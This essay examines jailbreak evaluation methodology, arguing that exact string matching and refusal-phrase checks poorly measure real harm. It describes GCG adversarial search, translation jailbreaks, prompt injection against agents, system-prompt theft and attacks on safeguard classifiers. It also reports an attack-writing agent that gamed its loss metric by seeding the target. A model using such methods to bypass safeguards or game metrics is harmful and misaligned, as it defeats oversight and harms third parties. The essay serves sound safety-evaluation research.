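# Exact target-string matching as a surrogate endpoint for jailbreak harm

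## Jailbreaks, attack success rates and surrogate endpoints

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. To compare jailbreaks, researchers need a rule for deciding when one has worked, and the simplest rules look for a fixed string of text in the model's output. Under exact target-string matching, an attack succeeds only if the output reproduces the whole of a text that the researchers chose in advance. Looser rules accept any output that begins with a set phrase of agreement, or any output that contains no stock refusal phrase. None of these rules measures harm, which is the reason for studying jailbreaks. Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measures that stand in for an outcome too slow or too expensive to observe, and they have developed tests of when to trust them.

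A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Training on large amounts of text gives the model its knowledge, some of it dangerous. Developers then add refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining harmful requests. This makes a refusal the most likely answer, but not a certain one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests a hundred times each without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a second model that graded the answers judged at least one of the hundred a success. A jailbreak makes such an answer more likely, for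 example by wrapping the request in a story or translating it into a language that the refusal training covered poorly.

Developers rarely rely on refusal training alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they layer safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. As a result, attacks have become slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but that testers had still broken every system they tried.

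### From a harmful request to a success rate

Jailbreak experiments mostly follow the same steps. Researchers start with a list of harmful requests. They apply an attack, which rewrites or adds to each request while keeping its aim, and send the result to the model. A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests with a successful response.

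Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used this method in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, testing eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. They also sent every request without an attack. The models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attacked ones, so the attacks accounted for only 7.57 percentage points of the 18.65% ASR.

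In symbols, let $q_i$ be one of $n$ requests, $y_i$ the model's response to the attacked version of it, and $J$ the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i).$$

Suppose a study has five requests, and its judge is a program that searches each response for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

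| What the model writes | Program's verdict | Can the attacker now do harm that was out of reach before? |
|---|---|---|
| A stock apology and nothing else | failure | no |
| The request itself, translated back into English | success | no |
| Cheerful agreement, then facts from any encyclopedia | success | no |
| Correct, specific instructions, not available elsewhere | success | yes |
| An apology and a warning, then instructions just as good | failure | yes |

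The program counts three of the five cases as successes, an attack success rate of 60%. The attacker gains something in two cases, and the program counts one of those as a failure.

A judge can also be a person, a classifier (a model trained to sort responses into classes) or a language model with written instructions. Judges also differ in what they count as success. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published ASRs, and one reason they give is that no standard definition of success exists. Some studies require only that the model avoid an open refusal, others require a real attempt at an answer, and others require the answer to achieve the harmful aim.

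Repeated attempts can inflate the attack success rate (ASR) even with a perfect judge. Many studies allow $K$ attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is $1-(1-0.01)^{90}$, or about 60%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 160 requests from Llama 2, at a setting that makes its choices more random. Counted this way, the ASR was 83% with no jailbreak applied. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, with a judge that Chouldechova and colleagues expect to agree largely with theirs.

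### Blood pressure and strokes

An endpoint is an outcome that a clinical trial measures. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers expect it to predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes. The outcome that matters is the true endpoint, which Manyara and colleagues call the target outcome.

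Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate endpoint. Lowering it doesn't make a patient fitter or feel better right away, as Ellenberg (1993) pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints*. Doctors lower it because high pressure leads to strokes and heart attacks, and trials have shown that lowering it prevents some of them. The *Update of the clinical guideline for hypertension diagnosis and treatment in Iran* cites a pooled analysis of 123 studies with 613,815 participants, in which each 10 mmHg fall in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) cut the risk of stroke by 23 to 33%. Because of such evidence, the maker of a new blood pressure drug has to show only that the drug lowers blood pressure.

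The evidence supports blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke in particular. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, pooled 18 trials and estimated that a drug has to lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mmHg more than the control before one can predict fewer strokes. The same trials yielded no such threshold for deaths from all causes. Validating a surrogate for one outcome therefore does not validate it for another.

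Researchers accept surrogates because measuring the true endpoint is slow and expensive. Most patients in a trial never have a stroke, so a trial that counts strokes must follow many people for a long time. The 18 trials ran for between one and eight years, and the largest had 17,354 patients. By contrast, one trial described by Manyara and colleagues measured blood pressure two months after assigning patients to treatment. Waiting for the true endpoint can also be unethical, because it can mean watching people come to harm that a treatment might have prevented. Between 2010 and 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. But the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* warns that some therapies improved a validated surrogate in one setting and proved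 useless or harmful in another, usually through effects that the surrogate did not capture.

Jailbreak researchers have the same reasons to use a surrogate, and perhaps stronger ones. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) needed verdicts on about 215,000 responses. Its main judge was a free and very fast program that searched them for 30 refusal phrases, and a language model served as a second judge. Nobody could measure actual harm on that scale, and nobody should let attackers hurt people in order to measure it. *JailbreakEval* (2024) found that string matching was the second most used method of judging, with a share of 23.1%. Some researchers have since turned against it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, keeps checks for refusal phrases only as an auxiliary diagnostic, on the ground that they measure the format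 of a response and not its content.

### Requests as patients, attacks as treatments

In medical terms, the request is the patient, the attack or defence is the treatment, the string match is the surrogate, $S$, and harm is the true endpoint, $T$. For a single request, $S$ is 1 if the output matches and 0 if it does not, and $T$ is 1 if the response enables the attacker to do harm they could not do before. A trial tests one attack or one defence on a set of requests, and the ASR under string matching is the average of $S$ over the set.

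Others have drawn parts of this parallel. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a rule from the theory of surrogates to AI safety tests. Under this rule, a proxy supports claims about the outcome that matters only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) treats each change to a product built on a language model as a clinical trial, and asks whether changes in test scores predict changes in what happens to users. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR of 65% for one jailbreak and 40% for another with three-year survival rates of 65% and 40% in a drug trial; in both cases, the numbers alone are not enough to tell which is better.

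The analogy with blood pressure is imperfect. Doctors prescribe drugs to lower blood pressure and developers add defences to lower the match rate, but attackers design attacks to raise it. More importantly, a stroke happens to the patient who had the high blood pressure, whereas a jailbreak harms other people, and only after an attacker acts on the answer. String matching doesn't measure anything that happens after the model stops writing.

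With $S$ and $T$ each taking two values, every response falls into one of four cells.

| | Harm ($T=1$) | No harm ($T=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Match ($S=1$)** | correctly counted success | overcounting |
| **No match ($S=0$)** | undercounting | correctly counted failure |

String matching overcounts when it records a harmless response as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case in attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model that graded refusal, specificity and persuasiveness counted four (2.7%). Of 50 final responses the researchers examined from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. The grading model can also be wrong, but a translated request seems unlikely to help anyone.

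Exact matching undercounts harm when a harmful response doesn't match the target string. *SoK* describes the typical case, in which the response opens with a warning or disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content anyway, so a check of the opening counts it as a refusal.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a false success inflates the reported ASR. A missed success lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out, and a plausible ASR is poor evidence that the verdicts behind it are right. If the program in the five-request example had recognised the encyclopedia facts as worthless, its ASR would have matched the true figure of 40%, even though two of its five verdicts would still have been wrong.

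### Four premises between a match and harm

Anyone who reads a match rate as a measure of harm relies on an argument with four premises:

1. A match shows that the attack has overcome refusal.
2. Overcoming refusal yields usable content.
3. Usable content gives the attacker an ability that the attacker lacked.
4. Differences in match rates between attacks or defences reflect differences in harm.

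A match can occur even when refusal has not failed, because a model that cannot decode a disguised request will not refuse it on safety grounds. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that a model has to decode, below which the model responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. A program that looks for refusal phrases will find none in this output and count the attack as a success.

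Even when a jailbreak really does get past refusal, the response may be poor. Maple and colleagues point to responses that look cooperative but are too vague to act on. Even a good response may add nothing to what the attacker could find in a library. Davies distinguishes a model saying something toxic once from a reusable jailbreak that carries a user through a harmful process with many steps. Both would score as a match, but only the reusable jailbreak is much of a worry.

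The premise about differences needs its own evidence, because it can fail even when most single verdicts are right. It can also hold when many are wrong. For example, if string matching overcounted every attack's successes by the same amount, the ranking of attacks would not change. Schultzberg proves more generally that a surrogate can meet the strictest conditions within every trial and still predict nothing across trials, and that the reverse is also possible. In AI safety, this evidence is mostly missing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that scoring schemes rarely specify whether a difference in scores corresponds to a proportional change in risk.

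Chouldechova and colleagues give the algebra for how a judge's errors distort a comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of success, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of true successes that the judge counts, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of true failures that it counts as successes by mistake. With one response per request, the ASR to expect is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

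In the five-request example, $\alpha$ is 2/5, $\mathrm{TPR}$ is 1/2 and $\mathrm{FPR}$ is 2/3, which gives the 60% that the program reported. Suppose instead that two models have the same true rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge counts as successes 90% of true successes and 30% of failures on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second, the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. The first model looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

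Error rates do seem to shift in practice. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models as an automated judge. On responses that people had labelled, this judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it had flagged safe responses at the same rate on the benchmark, the ASR would have been at least 37.9%, even if every response had been harmless. The ASR was 18.65%, so the judge must have erred at a different rate there.

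## What it means to match a target string

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse requests about stealing biscuits, and someone uses a jailbreak to ask it how to take the tin from the office kitchen. A researcher can check the response against fixed text in three ways.

Exact match requires the output to reproduce the whole target string, token for token, such as "Sure, here is how to steal the biscuits: wait until noon." Prefix match requires only that the output begin with a fixed affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is how to steal the biscuits". Refusal-phrase matching, also called keyword matching, checks that the output contains none of the phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and uses no target.

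| Response | Exact match | Prefix match | Refusal-phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to steal the biscuits: wait until noon." | success | success | success |
| "Sure, here is how to steal the biscuits: don't, because Priya baked them." | failure | success | success |
| "Stealing biscuits is wrong." | failure | failure | success |
| "I'm sorry you missed breakfast. The tin is on the top shelf, and the kitchen is empty at noon." | failure | failure | failure |

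Each rule is looser than the one to its left, at least on these responses. The last response fails all three rules, even though it would help a thief most.

"Stealing biscuits is wrong" is a refusal, but it contains no phrase on the list. According to *REFLECTOR* (2026), models often refuse in unlisted words or output noise such as a row of hash signs, and a phrase search counts both as successful attacks. A list can also count a helpful answer as a refusal. The one in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) contains "As an", which would match a sentence that begins "As an example". Each study has its own list, as *JailbreakEval* notes, and some add other conditions. The 30-phrase program in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* also requires a response of at least ten characters and treats a block by the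 model's provider as a refusal.

Papers use inconsistent names for string-matching tests. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call a search for refusal phrases "prefix-based", although it doesn't check for an affirmative opening. *PandaGuard* (2025) uses "prefix-matching" for a test of whether the response begins with a refusal phrase. In *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), "prefix matching" means a search for refusal phrases anywhere in the response. A response that complies in full and then adds "I am sorry this is so long" would count as a jailbreak under the test in *PandaGuard* but as a refusal under the one in *Leveraging the Context*. *GuidedBench* (2025) uses clearer labels. It calls a search NegativeKeyword if finding a listed phrase means the attack failed,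 and PositiveKeyword if finding one means the attack succeeded.

### The probability of a whole string

Because a language model gives every possible next token a probability, one can work out how likely it is to write a given string. Let $x$ be the input and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ the tokens of the target. The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the target tokens before it. The target loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

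$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. Many automated attacks search for an input that makes the loss small.

Exact match is strict because even one misplaced comma makes it fail, so the probability of a match is the product of the probabilities of all the target's tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the first eight tokens appear about two times in three, a 16-token string appears with probability $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$, and a 44-token string with probability $0.95^{44} \approx 0.10$. For an even chance of producing all 44 tokens, the model would need to give each one a probability of about 0.984.

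These figures assume that the model picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. In some experiments it always takes the likeliest token instead, so the string appears either always or never. A string with a high loss can then match when one with a lower loss does not. Suppose each token of a 16-token target has a probability of 0.51. The whole string has a probability of about 0.00002, so its loss is high, but the model writes it every time because each token is the likeliest at its position. If instead fifteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.40, with another token at 0.60 in that position, the string's probability is about 0.34 and its loss is far lower, but the model never writes it.

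### Harmful strings and harmful behaviours

Exact matching as a test for jailbreaks goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark called AdvBench. Half of AdvBench consists of 500 harmful strings, including threats, slurs and misinformation, which range from 3 to 44 tokens and average 16. The attacker has to make the model output a given string exactly. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviours, which are requests such as one for a tutorial on identity theft. For these, the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the request, and judging that may take a human. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours themselves, and a model without refusal training generated new ones from these examples.

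Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for input tokens that lower the target loss. They compared it with AutoPrompt, an earlier search method, on the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours. The target models were Llama 2 and Vicuna, both open-weight models from 2023.

| Model | Attack | Strings, exact match | Behaviours, reasonable attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
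| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 57% | 56% |

GCG beats AutoPrompt in every comparison, but its lead varies greatly with the measure. On Vicuna, GCG leads by 63 percentage points on exact string matches and by 4 on behaviours. AutoPrompt got Vicuna to attempt nearly every behaviour, but the string results alone would make it look like a weak attack. On Llama 2, GCG leads by 54 points on strings and 11 on behaviours. Two weaker methods never produced an exact match on either model, although one of them got Vicuna to attempt 11% of the behaviours.

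The two columns use different items, so comparing them can't show how often a model that complies with a request also reproduces a target string. The attacks also had more freedom with the strings, because the search controlled the whole of the user's message. For behaviours, it could only add tokens after a harmful request, which the model could still read and refuse. This may be why GCG did no worse on Llama 2 under the stricter rule.

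Published rates vary widely even for a single attack on a single model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five for GCG on AdvBench with Llama 2: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. It attributes the spread mostly to chance in the search. Differences in set-up must matter too, because Zou and colleagues got the 88% when one set of added tokens had to work on 25 behaviours at once, and 56% (the rate in the table) when they attacked each behaviour separately.

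Later work often credits the AdvBench researchers with the refusal-phrase test. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* attributes its list of phrases to them, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* attributes its criterion to them. But the AdvBench paper itself counts an attack as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the request, which is harder to automate but closer to measuring harm.

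### Why the attack aims only at an opening

Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target for the behaviours, for two reasons. A fixed answer treats one text as the only correct output, when many answers would be acceptable and some may be much easier for the model to generate. A fixed answer also fits only one request, and they wanted added tokens that would work on any request.

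"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" uses as its target an affirmative opening that repeats the request, of the form "Sure, here is how to ...", and leaves the rest of the response open. The reasoning is that a model that begins this way will probably go on to answer. The paper rejects the shorter target "Sure" because an input could produce it by changing the subject, for example by getting the model to agree to tell a joke.

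The loss in the behaviours experiments is itself a stand-in for compliance, and Zou and colleagues found a sign that it can mislead. In one run they searched for tokens that worked on four open-weight models at once, and during the search they tested the tokens on models not used in it. In the first half of the run, the loss dropped steeply and success on the other models rose, but in the second half the loss levelled off and that success began to fall. The researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the search had begun to exploit quirks of the four models.

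Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Guiding not Forcing*. They argue that the usual target imposes two demands unrelated to harm. The model must open with "Sure", though a model that complies may well start with "To make ..." instead. It must also match every later token in the target, including line breaks and bold type, which vary between models. Meeting these demands makes the attack specific to one model's usual phrasing and formatting.

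They tested this by searching on Llama 3 and trying the results on seven other models, using a classifier rather than a string match to judge success. With both requirements in place, the average success rate on the other models was 18.4%. Removing both raised it to 50.3%, and raised the rate on Llama 3 itself from 31.5% to 85.2%. Nearly all of the gain on the other models came from removing the requirement for an unnatural opening, which gave 44.8% on its own. Removing only the requirement on later tokens gave 14.1%, slightly worse than removing neither. An attack can therefore be better at producing one particular text but worse at getting models to comply.

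### What an attacker learns from an exact match

Checking a response for an exact match requires a copy of the target string. If the attacker does the checking, they had the string before the attack began, so they can't learn its contents, such as a recipe, from a match.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put this in formal terms. They describe one kind of attacker who wins if the model's output belongs to a set of forbidden strings, and they assume that both the attacker and the model's operator know the set. Their second kind of attacker wants to learn the answer to a harmful question. For that attacker, they measure the leak by the change in the attacker's belief. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacker gave the correct answer before using the model, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. The leak is

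$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

An attacker who already knows the answer has $p_0 = p_1 = 1$, and since $\log 1 = 0$, the leak is zero whatever the model writes. An attacker who was guessing among four options and becomes 90% sure has $p_0 = 0.25$ and $p_1 = 0.9$, for a leak of about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Without the factor $p_1$ in front, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

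Glukhov and colleagues also showed that knowledge can leak without any forbidden string. They gave a small model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry and let it query a larger model. The small model either sent only innocent-looking partial questions and combined the answers, or used a known jailbreak method. For one of the two small models tested, the average leak on biology was 0.95 with the partial questions and 0.43 with the jailbreak. A test for forbidden outputs would have missed most of what leaked through the partial questions.

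Forcing a model to output a target string is a poor way to check whether the string is true, as an attacker might want to do with a recipe from an unreliable forum. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write new attack algorithms, and scores the algorithms by their target loss on sequences of ten random tokens. The best algorithms drove this loss close to zero. If a search can force a false recipe as easily as a true one, getting the true one as output is no evidence that it works. An attacker who wanted confirmation would do better to ask the model whether the recipe works, without fixing the answer in advance.

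The same experiment produced a clear case of a match without information. Because the input was longer than the target, an agent running on GPT-5.5 could start the search from an input that already contained the target. This gave the lowest loss of any method on new random targets, 0.04 against 0.24 for the best legitimate one. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison because the trick changed the starting point and didn't improve the search. On a more realistic task, it did worse than an older method with well-chosen settings.

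An exact match does show the attacker that they can control the model's output to the letter. Zou and colleagues describe the strings half of AdvBench in similar terms, as a test of fine control. Control can be a step towards harm, but it isn't new knowledge. The argument also applies only to the text that the attacker fixed in advance. After a prefix match, the model continues with text the attacker has not seen, which may be useless but may also contain new knowledge.

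### When the string itself does the harm

The argument assumes that the harm lies in what the attacker learns. Some strings do harm in another way. The simplest case is a threat, which harms the person who receives it even though the attacker already knows the words. Several AdvBench strings are threats, including one to kill a family unless the reader hands over a password. Still, the attacker could have sent the same words by email. The model adds to the harm only if it reaches people the attacker can't, or if the words carry more weight coming from it, as they might from a bank's own chatbot. In the AdvBench experiments, no victim received the threats. Other strings in the set do no harm even in this way, such as one that introduces instructions for making a bomb from household items but ends before giving any.

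The case for exact matching is much stronger when the output is a command. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or making payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. This isn't strictly a jailbreak, because the user is innocent and the command may be one the model would carry out for its user, but it is often scored the same way. If the agent issues a payment order that an attacker planted, the money is transferred even though the attacker learns nothing from the output.

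The details of the string matter here because a thief gains nothing from a payment to the wrong account. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives no credit unless the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool by its exact name. The call earns 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.6 depends on the details passed to the tool. Numbers must match exactly, while text earns credit for the share of characters it has in common with the target. An attack counts as successful if it scores above 0.99. This requires nearly an exact match, except that the text comparison ignores the order of the characters. If a tool stores account numbers as text, a payment order with two digits swapped would get full marks even though the money would go to the wrong account.

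*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) checks exact values and recipients in the log of the agent's tool calls. Human reviewers agreed with 97.2% of a sample of its automatic verdicts, which covered both the attacks and the user's own task. This high agreement makes sense because whether a message went to a particular address is a question with a definite answer. However, the rest of the test set-up can still change the result. On a test called InjecAgent, *Heads of Security* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent's first tool call names the attacker's tool. It reports a 5% success rate against a defended model for which another set-up gives 0.5%. The two set-ups differ in how they lay out the input, read the output and choose the cases.

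*Claudini* also includes an attack on a safeguard model that judges whether requests are safe. The target string was the model's code for "safe". The best new algorithm produced this verdict on 80% of 40 dangerous requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Matching the target means the safeguard has failed, because the verdict lets the request through, but the attacker still has to get the model behind the safeguard to answer.

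### A harmless word in place of a command

In many injection tests, the attacker tries to make the model output the word "Hacked", a harmless stand-in for a real command, instead of doing what the user asked. *SecAlign* (2024) also tried "Hello World" and "Serendipity" to check whether the choice of word matters, and counted an attack as successful if the word appeared anywhere in the response. The strongest attacks succeeded 84% to 92% of the time against the undefended model and at most 1% of the time against the model with the new defence. The result therefore didn't depend on the word, but these tests don't establish whether it carries over to real commands.

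Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, define success as a response or action that fulfils the attacker's objective. They tested the same models on whether they output the word "Hacked" and on realistic agent tasks. Their defence cut the attack success rate against a version of Llama 3 from 95.7% to 0.5% on the word test, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with tools. The two tests ranked the undefended Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o in opposite orders. GPT-4o never output the word, but attacks against it succeeded 20.4% of the time on AgentDojo, so a perfect score on the word test did not mean that the agent was safe. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison with commercial models is not like for like, since those come with defences of their own.

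A target string can also appear by chance if the model might write it anyway. *LongPIBench* (2026) therefore runs each task without an attack first. In its paper-review task, the model's output met the attacker's goal 3% of the time without any injection. A random ten-token target would almost never appear by chance, but the more natural the target, the more a study needs such a baseline.

### When the tester holds the string and the attacker does not

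*RogueMerge* (2026) studies attacks hidden in models that developers combine with others, and its measure depends on the attacker's aim. It uses a classifier for jailbreaks. It uses exact match for backdoors, where a hidden trigger makes the model output a fixed sequence, and for the theft of system prompts, a developer's private instructions to a model.

In the theft case, the tester already has the private text and can compare it with the output, while the attacker sees it for the first time. The same is true of a patient's record or a password in the model's input. In Glukhov and colleagues' formula, $p_0$ is close to zero and $p_1$ may be close to one, so a match can be a large leak. Exact match is a good measure here because the attacker wants this particular text, and a near match, such as a password that is almost right, is usually useless.

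Exact matching is too strict for records and instructions, since a paraphrase can reveal everything that matters and still fail the test. An attacker may also learn about a secret without the model restating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which the attacker sends a series of prompts to a model that has a secret in its input, then infers from the harmless-looking responses whether the secret has some property. The attacker can prepare by learning how the model's responses vary with different secrets. No response has to contain any part of the secret, so an exact-match test could record no leak.

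## What real jailbreak harm would be

A matched string may show only that an attacker can control what a model writes. Testing whether it indicates anything worse requires choosing a true endpoint. There are at least five candidates, each closer to harm and harder to measure than the one before. Suppose an attacker asks a jailbroken model how to break into a neighbour's garden shed.

| Endpoint | A case that gets this far and no further |
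|---|---|
| No refusal | The model writes a cheerful paragraph about the history of sheds. |
| On-topic compliance | The model explains how to pick a lock, but the steps are vague and suit a different lock. |
| Specific and correct content | The steps would open this lock, but so would those in the first video the attacker finds online. |
| Uplift | The model points out a flaw in the lock that the attacker would not have found, but the attacker loses his nerve. |
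| Harm done | The attacker opens the shed and steals a bicycle. |

Real responses fall short in the same ways. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. A search for refusal phrases eventually counted a success for every request, while their grading model accepted only half. From an informal reading, they put the figure at 42%.

A model can also comply but give a wrong answer. Anthropic had experts test Claude Mythos Preview for its April 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The experts used a version without safeguards, so refusal was not the obstacle, but one found that it proposed technical solutions that would guarantee failure. Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may miss errors outside their own field. A judge without expertise in the field could also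 miss such errors.

Correct answers to safety test questions often seem to provide no uplift. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that web searches and open-weight models without safety training are enough to solve most existing test tasks. To find questions on which a jailbreak could make a difference, they generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that strong models answered the same way, a safety-trained model refused, and weaker models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

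### Which answers people judge harmful

In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) asked people what makes a jailbroken answer harmful. They took ten harmful requests with good answers from HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests. They considered four attributes: an answer is actionable if it gives clear steps, informative if it gives relevant and meaningful detail, coherent if its parts fit together logically, and concise if it wastes no words. GPT-4 rewrote each answer in 16 versions, one for every combination of attributes present and absent. Twenty annotators then judged which attributes each of the 160 responses had and how harmful it was.

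The researchers analysed the ratings with lasso regression, which predicts harm from the attributes and shrinks the weight of any attribute that adds little. Informativeness had a weight of 0.45, actionability 0.11, coherence 0.01 and conciseness 0.00. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer was actionable (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but much less on whether it was concise (0.21). The zero weight for conciseness may therefore be partly due to noise.

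These weights describe how harmful an answer looks. Nobody tried to follow the instructions, and Chan and colleagues prioritized relevance over correctness, so a detailed answer that would fail in practice could still get a high harm rating. The study also didn't measure whether the annotators could have found the same information with a search engine. It is good evidence about what persuades a judge that an answer is harmful, but not about uplift.

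### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, over what other tools allow:

$$U = P(\text{task completed with the model}) - P(\text{task completed with other tools}).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people try to open a certain lock. Half have only a search engine, and half also have a jailbroken model that answers perfectly. The same answer is on the first page of search results, so 60 of 100 people succeed in each group, and $U = 0.60 - 0.60 = 0$. Now suppose the lock is obscure and a search finds nothing useful. Only 5 of 100 people succeed with the search engine alone, while 45 of 100 succeed when they also have the model, so $U = 0.40$. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100% in both cases, and a judge who gave the answers full marks would be right both times. The difference in $U$ comes from the search results,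 which no measure of the model's output can capture.

The result therefore depends on which other tools are used for comparison. Anthropic argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. In the Mythos Preview system card, it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, another AI model. Brown and colleagues subtract the success rate of a weak model without safeguards from that of an attack on a strong model, but both rates come from models answering questions, with no people involved.

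The same answer can score very differently under these definitions. If Kimi K3 already gives that answer, Beam adds nothing over Kimi K3 but may add a lot over the internet of 2023. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably use the first comparison. But if every developer does, each release can look harmless while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

### Trials with people

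The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only what they would use without it, and compare how many in each group complete the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems that need only a computer. They randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to one of the two conditions and had ten others alternate between them. Anthropic and Reflection ran smaller trials before releasing models.

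| Trial | Participants and comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with mid-2025 models and the internet, 76 with the internet only | Laboratory work that models making a virus, over 8 weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with mid-2025 models or the internet only | Eight sets of computer-based biology problems | Accuracy of about 17% with models, 5% without |
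| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | A written protocol for recovering a virus | 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6; no complete protocol |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | PhD chemists: 7 with the model, 3 with the internet only | A plan involving a novel chemical agent | Moderate uplift, with plans that were plausible on paper |
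| Reflection, Beam | 10 novices with Beam, 10 with Kimi K3 | A written plan for reconstructing a virus | Not statistically significant |

Such trials were rare until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one at Anthropic and none at six other AI companies. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials, which was one reason it gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety classification.

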